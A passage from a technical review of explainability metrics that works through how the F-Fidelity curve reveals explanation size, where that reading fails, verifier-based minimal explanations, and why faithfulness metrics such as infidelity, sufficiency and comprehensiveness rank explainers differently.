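| RFid+ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fid+ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With β = 0.05, the cap is 5 components. At size 10, the evaluator removes half of the explanation, or 5 important components, and the score is 0.25. At size 20, the cap limits removals to 5, so the score stays at 0.25. At size 40, only half of the explanation is important, so the 5 removed components include 2.5 important ones on average and the score is 0.125.

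With β = 0.2, the evaluator removes at most 20 components. At size 10, it removes 5 important components and the score is 0.25. At size 20, it removes 10 important components and the score is 0.5. At size 40, it removes 20 components, of which 10 are important on average, so the score is still 0.5. At size 80, it again removes 20, but only 5 are important on average, so the score falls to 0.25.

The curve is therefore flat from 10 to 20 with β = 0.05 and from 20 to 40 with β = 0.2. Both stretches have an end at 20, the true size. Their other end is βn/α, which an evaluator can calculate without running the model. With β = 0.1, the two ends coincide and the curve has a single peak at 20. (With β = 0.2, rounding causes small dips at odd sizes between 20 and 40. At size 21, for instance, the evaluator removes 10 components instead of 10.5, and the score is 0.476.)

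In this example the curve is constant only in the middle, although the introduction to the F-Fidelity paper calls it piecewise constant. Once the explanation is larger than both 20 and βn/α, the score is βn/s, which doesn't depend on the number of important components. Only the earlier part of the curve and the point where the score starts to fall give information about the true size.

Fid+ and RFid+ also stop rising at 20 here, but they never fall. On a real model, background components usually have a little influence, so these two scores would keep rising slowly and the bend at 20 would be hard to find. The cap makes the true size easier to see because it makes the score fall after that point.

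The flat stretch that ends at the true size is more reliable than the one that starts there. With β = 0.05, every removal between sizes 10 and 20 comes from the top tier and the number of removals is fixed, so the assumptions guarantee a constant score. With β = 0.2, the stretch from 20 to 40 lies in the gap the theorem doesn't cover. It is flat only because the score is exactly proportional and the other 80 components have no influence.

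To show the difference, we can give each of those 80 components a tenth of the weight of an important one. The total weight is then 28, and the score is the share of that weight that the evaluator removes.

| Score | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 40 | s = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFid+, β = 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| FFid+, β = 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

With β = 0.05, the score still starts to fall at 20, but with β = 0.2 the peak moves to 40, so an evaluator who took the peak as the explanation size would report twice the true size. This model breaks the lexicographic assumption but meets the weaker condition, so both parts of the theorem still hold.

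The theorem locates only the top tier, although Zheng and colleagues write that their metric can recover "the cluster sizes", in the plural. Lower tiers only change how steeply the score falls. Suppose that 20 components weigh 1 each, the next 30 weigh 0.5 each and the last 50 weigh nothing, and that the evaluator removes 5 at a time. The average weight removed is 5 at size 20, 3.75 at size 40, 3.5 at size 50 and 2.92 at size 60. The fall gets steeper after size 50, where the second tier ends, but a slight change of slope would be easy to miss in a noisy curve.

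### A procedure for finding the size

Zheng and colleagues suggest comparing curves for different values of β. An evaluator could do this as follows:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on random masks that remove up to the largest β to be tested. The same copy can serve for every smaller β, since only the evaluation changes.
2. Choose α and compute FFid+ at closely spaced sizes for each β.
3. Mark βn/α on each curve, and find the size at which the score starts to fall.
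4. Reduce β until that size stops moving. The size where it settles is the estimate.

In the example with 20 important components and α = 0.5, the results would be:

| β | βn/α | Flat stretch | Fall starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 20 to 50 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 20 to 40 | 40 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 20 to 30 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 20 | none | 20 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 |

Finding the fixed end of the flat stretch gives the same answer. Tracking where the fall starts is safer, because the curve doesn't have to be flat in the gap. Under the theorem's assumptions, the fall never starts before c₁, so every curve gives an upper limit on the true size, and a smaller β can tighten that limit.

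A single curve drawn with the default settings is easy to misread. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the cap takes effect at 20% of the input, whatever the model. In the proportional example, the fall would start at 20% whether the true size was 5%, 10% or 20%. Only the left end of the flat stretch would differ between these cases.

A small β removes fewer components, so the accuracy changes less. In a sensitivity study by Zheng and colleagues on images whose digits filled 20% of the area, FFid+ scores reached only about 0.04 with β = 0.05, compared with about 0.15 with β = 0.1. Sampling noise could hide a turn in such a low curve, so the evaluator would need more images or more random draws.

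Raising α also lowers βn/α, and it doesn't reduce the cap. In the 100-component example, α = 1 and β = 0.1 give a flat stretch from 10 to 20, the same as α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, but at a height of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The theorem allows any α up to 1. But a high α removes most or all of a small explanation at once, which leaves a more concentrated hole than the scattered masks used in fine-tuning leave.

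The spacing between the tested sizes limits the precision of the estimate. With steps of 5% of the input, as in the ranking experiments, an evaluator can't distinguish a true size of 21% from one of 24%. The evaluator could start with these steps and then test more sizes around the point where the curve turns.

FFid−, the loss from removing components outside the explanation, offers a check on the size estimate, though this check isn't part of the theorem. In the example with β = 0.2, FFid− falls from 0.2 at size 0 to 0.11 at size 10, and reaches 0 at size 20 because nothing important is left outside the explanation. With β = 0.05, it starts at only 0.05 but also reaches 0 at size 20. If FFid− is still clearly falling at the size where FFid+ turns, the evaluator has reason to doubt the estimate.

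### The check on colored digits

Zheng and colleagues tested the prediction on colored MNIST, a set of colored handwritten digits. They rescaled and cropped the images so that the digit's pixels filled a share γ of the area, set to 10, 15, 20 or 25%. This fixed the tier sizes, as the theorem requires, with the digit as the top tier and the background as the second. The classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers. They plotted one curve for each combination of γ, three values of α (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) and five values of β, for a total of 60 curves.

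They don't list the five values of β in their description of this test, but the sensitivity study on the same dataset used 0.05 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05. With those values, the proportional example predicts these flat stretches for digits that fill 20% of the image:

| β | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17–20% | 10–20% | 7–20% |
| 0.10 | 20–33% | none, peak at 20% | 14–20% |
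| 0.15 | 20–50% | 20–30% | 20–21% |
| 0.20 | 20–67% | 20–40% | 20–29% |
| 0.25 | 20–83% | 20–50% | 20–36% |

Zheng and colleagues report that the curves followed this pattern, with a plateau between the digit's true share and β/α. They conclude that an evaluator can infer the explanation size from the plateau. However, the curves had "smooth transitions rather than sharp changes", which they attribute to some pixels of a digit being more important than others. The theorem assumes that all of a digit's pixels are equally important.

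This is encouraging, but the evidence is visual. Zheng and colleagues give no estimated sizes or measure of error, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't know the answer could tell a 15% digit from a 20% one by its rounded curve. A blind test would settle this, with one person or program estimating γ from the curves alone and another comparing the estimates with the true values.

Most of the curves may also not have tested the theorem. If the five values of β were those of the sensitivity study, only 16 of the 60 curves had β/α no larger than γ. For those 16, the theorem implies that the curve starts to fall at the true size. In the other 44, the plateau lies in the gap that the theorem doesn't cover, and it is flat only if the background has almost no influence.

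Colored MNIST probably meets that condition unusually well. The digits in the original dataset are on a black background, and F-Fidelity removes a pixel by setting it to zero, which normally means black. Removing background pixels would then leave the image unchanged, so the second tier would not affect the prediction. Backgrounds in photographs carry some information, and Zheng and colleagues did not report a similar check on photographs, time series or text.

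## When the size reading goes wrong

The theorem for reading the explanation size off the FFid+ curve assumes a faithful explainer, a top tier of equally important components, the same number of them in every input, and a fine-tuned copy that can handle the removals. Real explainers and models can violate any of these assumptions. The worked examples below are illustrations, not published results. They again use an input with 100 components, 20 of which matter, and α = 0.5. Unless stated otherwise, the score is the share of the total importance that the evaluator removes.

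### An explainer that is half right

Suppose an explainer ranks 10 of the 20 important components first and scatters the other 10 at random among the remaining 90 places. With β = 0.02, the evaluator removes at most 2 components. The table compares this ranking with three others.

| Ranking | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 40 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
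| Half right | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Correct, but importance is unequal | 0.093 | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The half-right curve is flat from 4 to 10 and then falls, so an evaluator would report a size of 10, half the true one. Trying several values of β would not expose the mistake, because the fall also starts at 10 with β = 0.05. With the default β = 0.1, the curve peaks at the true size, 20, but only because the cap takes effect there.

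The lowest value FFid− reaches gives some warning. With β = 0.05, FFid− reaches zero at size 20 if the ranking is correct. With the half-right ranking, it falls to 0.028 at size 10 and stays there almost to the end, because the missing 10 components are still outside the explanation. An evaluator should therefore check how low FFid− gets as well as where it stops falling, although on a real model it may never reach zero.

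In an additive model, the capped score is proportional to the average importance of the components in the explanation, so it falls when the explainer adds a component less important than the average so far. The turning point therefore depends on the explainer's ranking as well as on the model. A random ranking has no turning point on average, because its curve rises until the cap takes effect and then stays flat.

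### Components that are not equally important

The last row of the table keeps the ranking correct but gives the 20 components weights that decrease from 20 to 1 in steps of 1. The average weight falls from the first component on, so the score starts to fall as soon as the cap takes effect. This happens at size 10 with β = 0.05, at size 4 with β = 0.02 and at size 2 with β = 0.01. The curve falls at almost the same rate before and after size 20, so its shape does not reveal that size.

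The theorem still technically holds here, because the top tier has only one component. An evaluator who lowers β step by step will see that the estimate never settles and can conclude that the input has no clear-cut explanation size. With only a single curve, the evaluator would report a size that depends entirely on the settings. The rounded curves for colored MNIST digits may be a milder case of this problem.

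### Redundant evidence

Now suppose the 20 components are equally important but redundant, and the model classifies the input correctly until more than half of them are removed. With β = 0.05, the evaluator never removes more than 5, so the score is zero at every size. This flat line satisfies the theorem but gives no information about the size of the true explanation.

A larger β can make the size reading worse. With β = 0.2, the score is still zero at size 20, because the evaluator removes exactly 10 components and the model can spare them. The curve peaks at size 40, twice the true size, where the evaluator removes 20 components and the chance that more than 10 of them are important is 0.38.

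Setting α to 1 helps, but only for a narrow range of β. With β = 0.15, the score is 1 from size 11 to size 24 and then falls. With β = 0.11, it starts to fall after size 20, the correct size. With β = 0.10, it is zero at every size. An evaluator who keeps lowering β until the estimate settles would therefore reach the correct size and, with the next small decrease, get only zeros.

This follows from redundancy, because the prediction cannot change if the evaluator leaves any sufficient set of components intact. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* formalizes this for graphs, where an explanation has nonzero necessity only if it overlaps every minimal sufficient subgraph. In the example, any 10 of the 20 components are sufficient, so the evaluator has to break all 184,756 minimal sufficient sets at once to change the prediction.

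Fine-tuning probably makes redundancy more common, because it trains the copy to predict well when parts of the input are missing. This training makes the copy's predictions more trustworthy, but it also flattens the curve that the evaluator uses to read the explanation's size.

### Inputs with different sizes

The curve is an average over many inputs. Suppose half of them have 10 influential components and half have 30, so that the mean is 20. With β = 0.05 and a correct ranking, the scores are:

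| Inputs | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 30 | s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 influential components | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 30 influential components | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.125 |

The average peaks at 10, and nothing marks 20. The fall does become steeper after 30, but noise could easily hide the change.

Sizes vary this much in practice, at least by a related measure. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) computed the smallest set of features that guarantees a model's prediction for each of many inputs from nine tabular datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset on the risk of reoffending, the set averaged 19.7% of the features, with a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points. On California house prices, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

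Drawing a separate curve for each input would avoid the averaging, but it takes many more random draws. For an input with 30 influential components, the score falls only from 0.17 at size 30 to 0.125 at size 40. If these are the chances that a random removal changes the prediction, an evaluator would need more than a thousand draws at each size to tell them apart reliably, while the F-Fidelity default is 50.

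### Damage from the shape of the hole

The theorem also assumes that the copy's accuracy falls only because information is missing. Removing many pixels from a small patch may lower accuracy for other reasons too. This extra drop shrinks once the cap applies, because a larger explanation spreads the same number of removals over a wider area.

Suppose the extra loss is 0.2 times the share of the explanation the evaluator removes, and the explainer highlights a patch chosen without looking at the model. With β = 0.05, the average score is 0.15 at size 10, 0.10 at size 20 and 0.07 at size 50. The curve turns at size 10 even though the explainer has found nothing. Varying β exposes the problem here, because the false turn always appears where the cap takes effect. With β = 0.02, it moves to size 4.

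### The circularity

Zheng and colleagues claim to recover the true size only "given a faithful explainer", but the metric is supposed to establish faithfulness. To compare explainers at the right explanation size, an evaluator needs to know that size, but can only read it off the curve if an explainer is already known to be faithful.

F-Fidelity can rank explainers by the area under the curve without knowing the size, so the procedure is not fully circular. The evaluator could then read the size from the winner's curve. However, the winner is only known to be better than the other candidates. If the candidates are the half-right explainer and a random one, the half-right explainer wins and the evaluator reports a size of 10.

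Chan and colleagues describe a similar "paradox" in testing metrics. Nobody can guarantee that one explanation is more faithful than another while researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Their diagnosticity test needs only pairs of explanations where one is very likely more faithful than the other. Such pairs are not enough to estimate the size of the true explanation, because an explainer that is very likely better than random can still miss half of the important components.

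Comparing curves from several explainers can rule out a wrong size. In an additive model with equally important components, no ranking can score above the correct one at any size. Suppose one explainer's curve has fallen to 0.056 at size 20 while another's is still at 0.10, with the same copy and settings. The first explainer must have missed important components, so its turning point at 10 is not the true size. If no explainer does better, the size could still be wrong, because all of them may have missed the same components.

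Agreement among unrelated explainers is stronger evidence, but it is convincing only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If two explainers each independently find a random 10 of the 20 important components, their top tens share only 5 on average, and the evaluator can see that components are missing. If both find the same 10, their top tens match perfectly but their top twenties share only about 11. Agreement then drops after size 10, which seems to confirm that the explanation has 10 components instead of 20.

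*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six explainers on a language model that judges how two sentences are related. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, particularly on the few highest-ranked words. Both alter the input and observe the output, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between, say, LIME and a gradient method would be.

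Evaluators also need to account for agreement that arises by chance. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that counting too many words as important artificially raises agreement between explainers. With 100 components, two random rankings share, on average, 20% of their top 20 and 80% of their top 80.

An evaluator could avoid this circularity more directly by planting a backdoor trigger of exactly 20 pixels and checking whether the explainer and the curve together give a size of 20. Any other size would be a clear reason to distrust the reading, although a size of 20 would not show that the explainer is equally good on ordinary images.

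### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

Another option is to look for the size without an explainer. In formal work on explanations, a set of features is sufficient if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. Researchers usually let the other features vary only within a chosen distance ε of their original values. A program called a verifier can prove that no such change alters the prediction, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a baseline or on a fine-tuned copy.

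"Smallest" has two meanings here. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its features makes it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which features 2 and 3 are sufficient together but not separately, while feature 1 is sufficient alone. Both sets are minimal, but only the set containing feature 1 is minimum.

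The usual way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and test them one by one, dropping each if the verifier confirms that the remaining ones are still sufficient. The result depends on the order in which the features are tested. Refaeli and colleagues compared this greedy search, using two orders, with a method that finds the true minimum for models whose features interact only within small separate groups. The table gives the average share of features included in the explanation, with ε = 0.1.

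| Dataset | Minimum | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| COMPAS | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% |

A greedy explanation can therefore be more than twice as large as necessary. Some of the gap on HELOC may come from searches that ran out of time, since the greedy searches averaged 50 to 54 minutes per input. A good search order puts unimportant features first, but the search is how we find out which features are unimportant. Boumazouza and colleagues call this "a circular dependency", and it closely resembles the problem with the FFid+ curve.

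Under standard assumptions, finding the minimum explanation for an ordinary neural network is harder than an NP-complete problem, because even checking one candidate set is NP-hard. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is just as hard for a sum of small networks that each use only a few features. Boumazouza and colleagues' *FAME* therefore uses approximate bounds to discard many pixels at once, then optionally refines the result with VeriX+, an existing search method. On a small network for handwritten digits, this gave explanations of 224 pixels on average, compared with 280 for VeriX+ alone, and both took about 14 seconds. On one of the four networks tested, *FAME* gave larger explanations than VeriX+, at 333 pixels against 313.

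The size also depends on ε. A larger ε lets the other features vary more, which can make the prediction harder to guarantee, so the minimum size grows or stays the same. At ε = 0.1, Refaeli and colleagues found that the minimum averaged only 1.6% of the features on a breast-cancer dataset, which suggests that many inputs needed no fixed features at all. An empty set is formally correct for such inputs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model made its prediction.

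Even an exact minimum measures something different from the true explanation size in the F-Fidelity theorem. In the redundant example, 20 components influence the prediction but any 10 are sufficient, so the minimum is 10. The right number depends on whether someone wants everything the model used (20) or the shortest adequate justification (10).

### Faster searches with weaker guarantees

For large image models, researchers usually replace the guarantee with a single test. They keep a set of pixels, blank out the rest and check whether the predicted class stays the same. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for approximately minimal sets that pass this test in 1,000 photographs with 15 models. The average set covered between 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt model and 25% for an Inception model. On the photographs with known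 labels, every model's sets were larger on average when the model was wrong than when it was right.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the blanked images were out of distribution, and suggest that the size of the set partly indicates how well a model tolerates such images. The fivefold difference therefore doesn't show that Inception bases its decisions on five times as much of the picture. Kelly and colleagues also require only that the top class stay the same, however low the model's confidence falls. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) instead requires 90% of the original score, with the rest of the image blurred, and often finds several minimal sets for one image.

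A test that allows exceptions can also be too easy to pass. Anchors accepts rules that hold almost always, and in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) its rules averaged just 0.19 features on a credit-card dataset. Almost all examples belonged to one class, so a rule with no conditions was usually accurate enough.

### Taking the size from the scores

An evaluator who trusts the explainer can choose a size for each input from the scores alone. Kamp and colleagues count a word as important if its score is above the sentence's average and higher than the scores of both neighboring words. This rule selected an average of 4.5 words for the version of SHAP they used and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients on the same model. People had marked 4 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3.

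These numbers cannot both be the model's true explanation size. Kamp and colleagues wanted to choose how many words to show a reader, for which the rule did about as well as using the average number of words that people had marked. The rule is designed to keep only the peak of a group of high-scoring words, so it would count none of the components in a solid block of 20 with equal scores.

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proposes keeping the top features until they account for a share τ of the total score. This works well if the unimportant features score zero, but it is sensitive to small nonzero scores among them. If 20 important features score 0.04 each and the other 80 score 0.0025 each, for a total of 1, the rule keeps the right 20 at τ = 0.8 but keeps 60 at τ = 0.9.

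### Choosing a size for the reader

Sometimes the size depends on the reader's needs. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can reason about only four or five interacting variables. US lenders face a similar limit when they tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine one bank's proposed procedure, which compares lists of a fixed length by the average contribution of their reasons.

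A fixed limit on the number of features should come with a measure of what it leaves out, because the limit is not an estimate of how many features matter. In an example from Koriche and colleagues, it takes six facts about an applicant to guarantee that the model approves the loan. A list of two, income and debt-to-income ratio, would leave an error of 2%, meaning that the model would reject 2% of the applicants who match on both. One can fix the length of the list and minimize this error, or fix the acceptable error and look for the shortest list. Both problems are computationally hard for neural networks in the worst case.

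An evaluator can also plot accuracy against the number of features and let the reader choose. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) does this for FLEX, a linear model that imitates a classifier across a whole dataset. Accuracy rises steadily as FLEX uses more features, and White argues that nobody should need to know the right number of features in advance to get a good explanation. FLEX had an advantage over its competitors because White fitted it to the examples used for scoring and fitted the others to separate ones.

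A steadily rising curve has no turning point, so the reader must decide how much accuracy is enough. But its height gives information that the capped FFid+ curve doesn't. If an evaluator keeps only the top components, the half-right explainer preserves 50% of the total importance at size 10 and 56% at size 20, while a correct ranking preserves all of it at size 20. The half-right explainer's curve still bends at 10, but its height there shows that half of the importance is missing. To see this on a real model, the evaluator has to blank out 80 or 90% of the input, which brings back the out-of-distribution problem that F-Fidelity's cap was meant to avoid.

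## Choosing between metrics that disagree

Two metrics may still rank the same explainers differently after an evaluator has dealt with fillers, leaking masks and fragile models. Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement will not remove every conflict, because "faithful" can mean several things and each meaning can have its own correct ranking.

### Three metrics, three winners

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, meaning that for some model and input they put two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can conflict with each of them in the same way. Its formula is

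INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

where φ holds the attribution scores, s is the model's score for the predicted class, and I is a random change subtracted from the input x. The product φ·I is the drop in output that the explanation implies, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Lower is better.

Their example is a model with four features, each either on or off. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. Infidelity is computed here by switching off one feature at a time, while the other two metrics use each explanation's top two features.

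| Explanation | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. A gives the exact effect of switching off each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, which makes A the worst explanation by sufficiency. The model has a defined output for every combination of features and all the scores are exact, so the disagreement is not due to measurement error.

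Infidelity can conflict with the other two metrics even in an additive model, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the weights are 5 and 4, scores of 10 and 8 are in the right order but have a higher infidelity (20.5) than scores of 4 and 5 (1), which are in the wrong order.

Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if their rankings differ by even one reversal, so the proof doesn't show how often they conflict in practice. Since two versions of a deletion test with different baselines would also meet this definition, the proof alone can't show that metrics are based on different concepts of faithfulness.

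### The three parts of a metric

To find where metrics disagree, Shanklin and colleagues describe each metric by the comparisons it makes between the input and altered versions of the input, how it evaluates each comparison, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and the table shows six of these.

| Metric | Comparisons | Judgment | Combination |
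|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | squared gap between implied and actual drop | average |
| Faithfulness Correlation | random groups of features replaced | actual drop, paired with the group's total score | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | explanation removed | drop in class score | one comparison |
| AOPC | top components replaced, at several sizes | drop in class score | average |
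| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to top components, at several sizes | change in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | only the explanation kept | score that remains | one comparison |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC score each comparison in the same way and differ only in which comparisons they make. AOPC and the prediction gap also differ in how they score a comparison. If disturbing the top components raises the class score, the increase counts against the explanation under AOPC but in its favor under the prediction gap.

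The scheme covers only tests of a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR. F-Fidelity fits only if we treat the fine-tuned copy as the model being explained.

### Different questions or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues give three possible reasons why metrics disagree. Researchers may have different ideas of faithfulness, such as whether an explanation must match the model's internal computation or only its outputs. They may share an idea but define it precisely in different ways. Or they may be trying to measure the same quantity, but with metrics that have different errors.

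They think the second reason explains most of the differences between these metrics. In their view, faithfulness is incompletely specified because an explanation must make a true claim about the model, but the claim is left unstated. Highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. A list of scores could be a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking, or a way to pick the top few features. Once an evaluator chooses a claim, that claim is either accurate or not.

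This is a good argument, but some of their other support is weaker. They include only metrics that judge explanations by the model's outputs, so it isn't surprising that those metrics share a standard of accuracy. They also argue that the metrics must define different quantities because each has its own exact formula, but different formulas can measure the same quantity with different accuracy, just as a badly calibrated scale and a good one both measure weight.

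The opposing view is that most disagreement is measurement error, which better metrics will remove. The best evidence for it comes from Rong and colleagues, whose less detectable fill made MoRF and LeRF agree much better on CIFAR-10. The SmoothGrad explainer had ranked last of four under one order and first under the other. With the new fill it ranked first under both, and the other three explainers also each ranked the same under both. Further evidence is that Blücher and colleagues got many different rankings from versions of a single removal test.

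If metrics disagree because of error, the disagreement should shrink as metrics improve, and it should be small for models that handle missing features well. If they disagree because they test different claims, sufficiency and comprehensiveness should still conflict in those models. The conflicts should be concentrated on inputs whose features duplicate or depend on each other, because the two metrics can't conflict at equal explanation sizes in an additive model. An evaluator could test this by planting a duplicate of the key feature in half of the images given to a vision transformer that drops missing patches.

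Existing results suggest that metrics disagree both because they measure different properties and because they contain error. The four-feature example shows that conflicts can occur without any error. But in *DocXEval*, AOPC and sufficiency ranked explainers similarly, although only AOPC tests necessity, so serious conflicts may be uncommon. Infidelity and one version of monotonicity agreed with no other metrics there, but neither showed statistically significant differences between the explainers, so their disagreement looks more like noise than a sign that they measure a different property.

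Pooling results can also hide agreement between metrics. Selbæk and Hammer's metric has a correlation of only 0.12 with infidelity over all their results, but 0.43 when they compare explainers on the same dataset, model and data split.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which side is wrong. In *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), deletion did not always rank heatmaps for a model's final prediction above heatmaps for its raw outputs. The paper does not conclude that deletion is faulty, because showing that would require an independently known answer.

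Explainers have a true ranking only for a given claim, baseline and explanation size. Even the theoretical standard in the F-Fidelity paper depends on such a choice. It tests only sufficiency, so a perfect measure of necessity could disagree with it.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues use US credit denials to show how a setting can narrow the choice of metric. Under official guidance, the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant must describe factors the lender actually scored and must not omit a principal one.

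Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons listed in the notice. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each factor contributes to the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant. The notice lists the factors that contribute most. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of Faithfulness Correlation, so the procedure implicitly uses a faithfulness metric.

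There are good grounds for using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see what fell short. One of the two example methods in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the guidance doesn't settle the matter. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the threshold, though its published illustration uses a more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

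There is no settled way to treat factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high credit utilization together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley shares are therefore 2 each for credit history and utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. The table extends the example by scoring three possible two-reason notices under four rules.

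| Notice | Average Shapley share | Average drop from fixing one factor | Drop from fixing both | Risk from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History and delinquency | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 3 |
| History and utilization | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bank's rule selects delinquency and inquiries, and so does sufficiency, shown in the last column. An applicant who can fix only one thing would learn more from the third notice, and an applicant who can fix two would gain most from the second. If the lender had recorded the utilization figure incorrectly, the first notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

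Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses Shapley shares for these notices must explain why dividing up joint effects should decide what applicants are told. They leave the other two parts of the metric, how to judge the comparisons and how to combine them, for later work.

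### Explainers that resemble the test

The choice of metric can also determine which explainer ranks first, because a removal metric works much like an explainer. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three explainers of a film-review classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures the change in the prediction. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE scores a phrase by blanking out the other words.

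| Explainer | Top words deleted, AOPC (higher is better) | Top words replaced, area (lower is better) | Other words blanked out, area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.666 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.702 | 0.984 |

Each explainer won the test that most resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such metrics to compare explainers. This goes too far, because the tests don't all measure the same property. The third test keeps the top words, so it measures sufficiency, and HEDGE may really be best at that. The first two tests differ only in how they remove words, so it is more worrying that they have different winners.

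For infidelity, one can calculate the winner in advance. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the explanation with the lowest possible score:

φ* = E[ I Iᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ I ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features, both equal to 1. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the best attribution scores are 0 and 0. If it removes the first feature, the second, or both, each equally often, the best scores are ⅓ and ⅓. The model is the same in both cases, and the exact Shapley values, ½ and ½, are not the best scores in either.

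### Explainers trained on the test

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) trains an explainer directly on deletion and insertion. The explainer, AHA, is a network that takes an image and outputs a heatmap. Ordinary training can't improve a ranking directly, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the order the same. The paper therefore replaces the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to the top k, and trains the network to make the area under the deletion curve small and the area under the insertion curve large.

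The comparison covers AHA and three other explainers of a vision transformer. ViT-CX and TIS measure how the output responds to masked or missing patches, while MDA searches for the patch order with the best deletion and insertion scores for each image. MAS is a version of insertion and deletion that also accounts for the size of the attribution scores. Higher is better in every column.

| Explainer | Optimized for the metric | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD, LeRF minus MoRF |
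|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | no | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |
| TIS | no | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | yes | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA | yes | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |

MDA beats TIS on the scores MDA was built to improve but loses to it on ROAD. AHA still ranks first on ROAD, but its lead over TIS falls from 0.151 to 0.012. These margins aren't strictly comparable because the scales differ, but most of AHA's apparent advantage seems specific to the metric it trained on.

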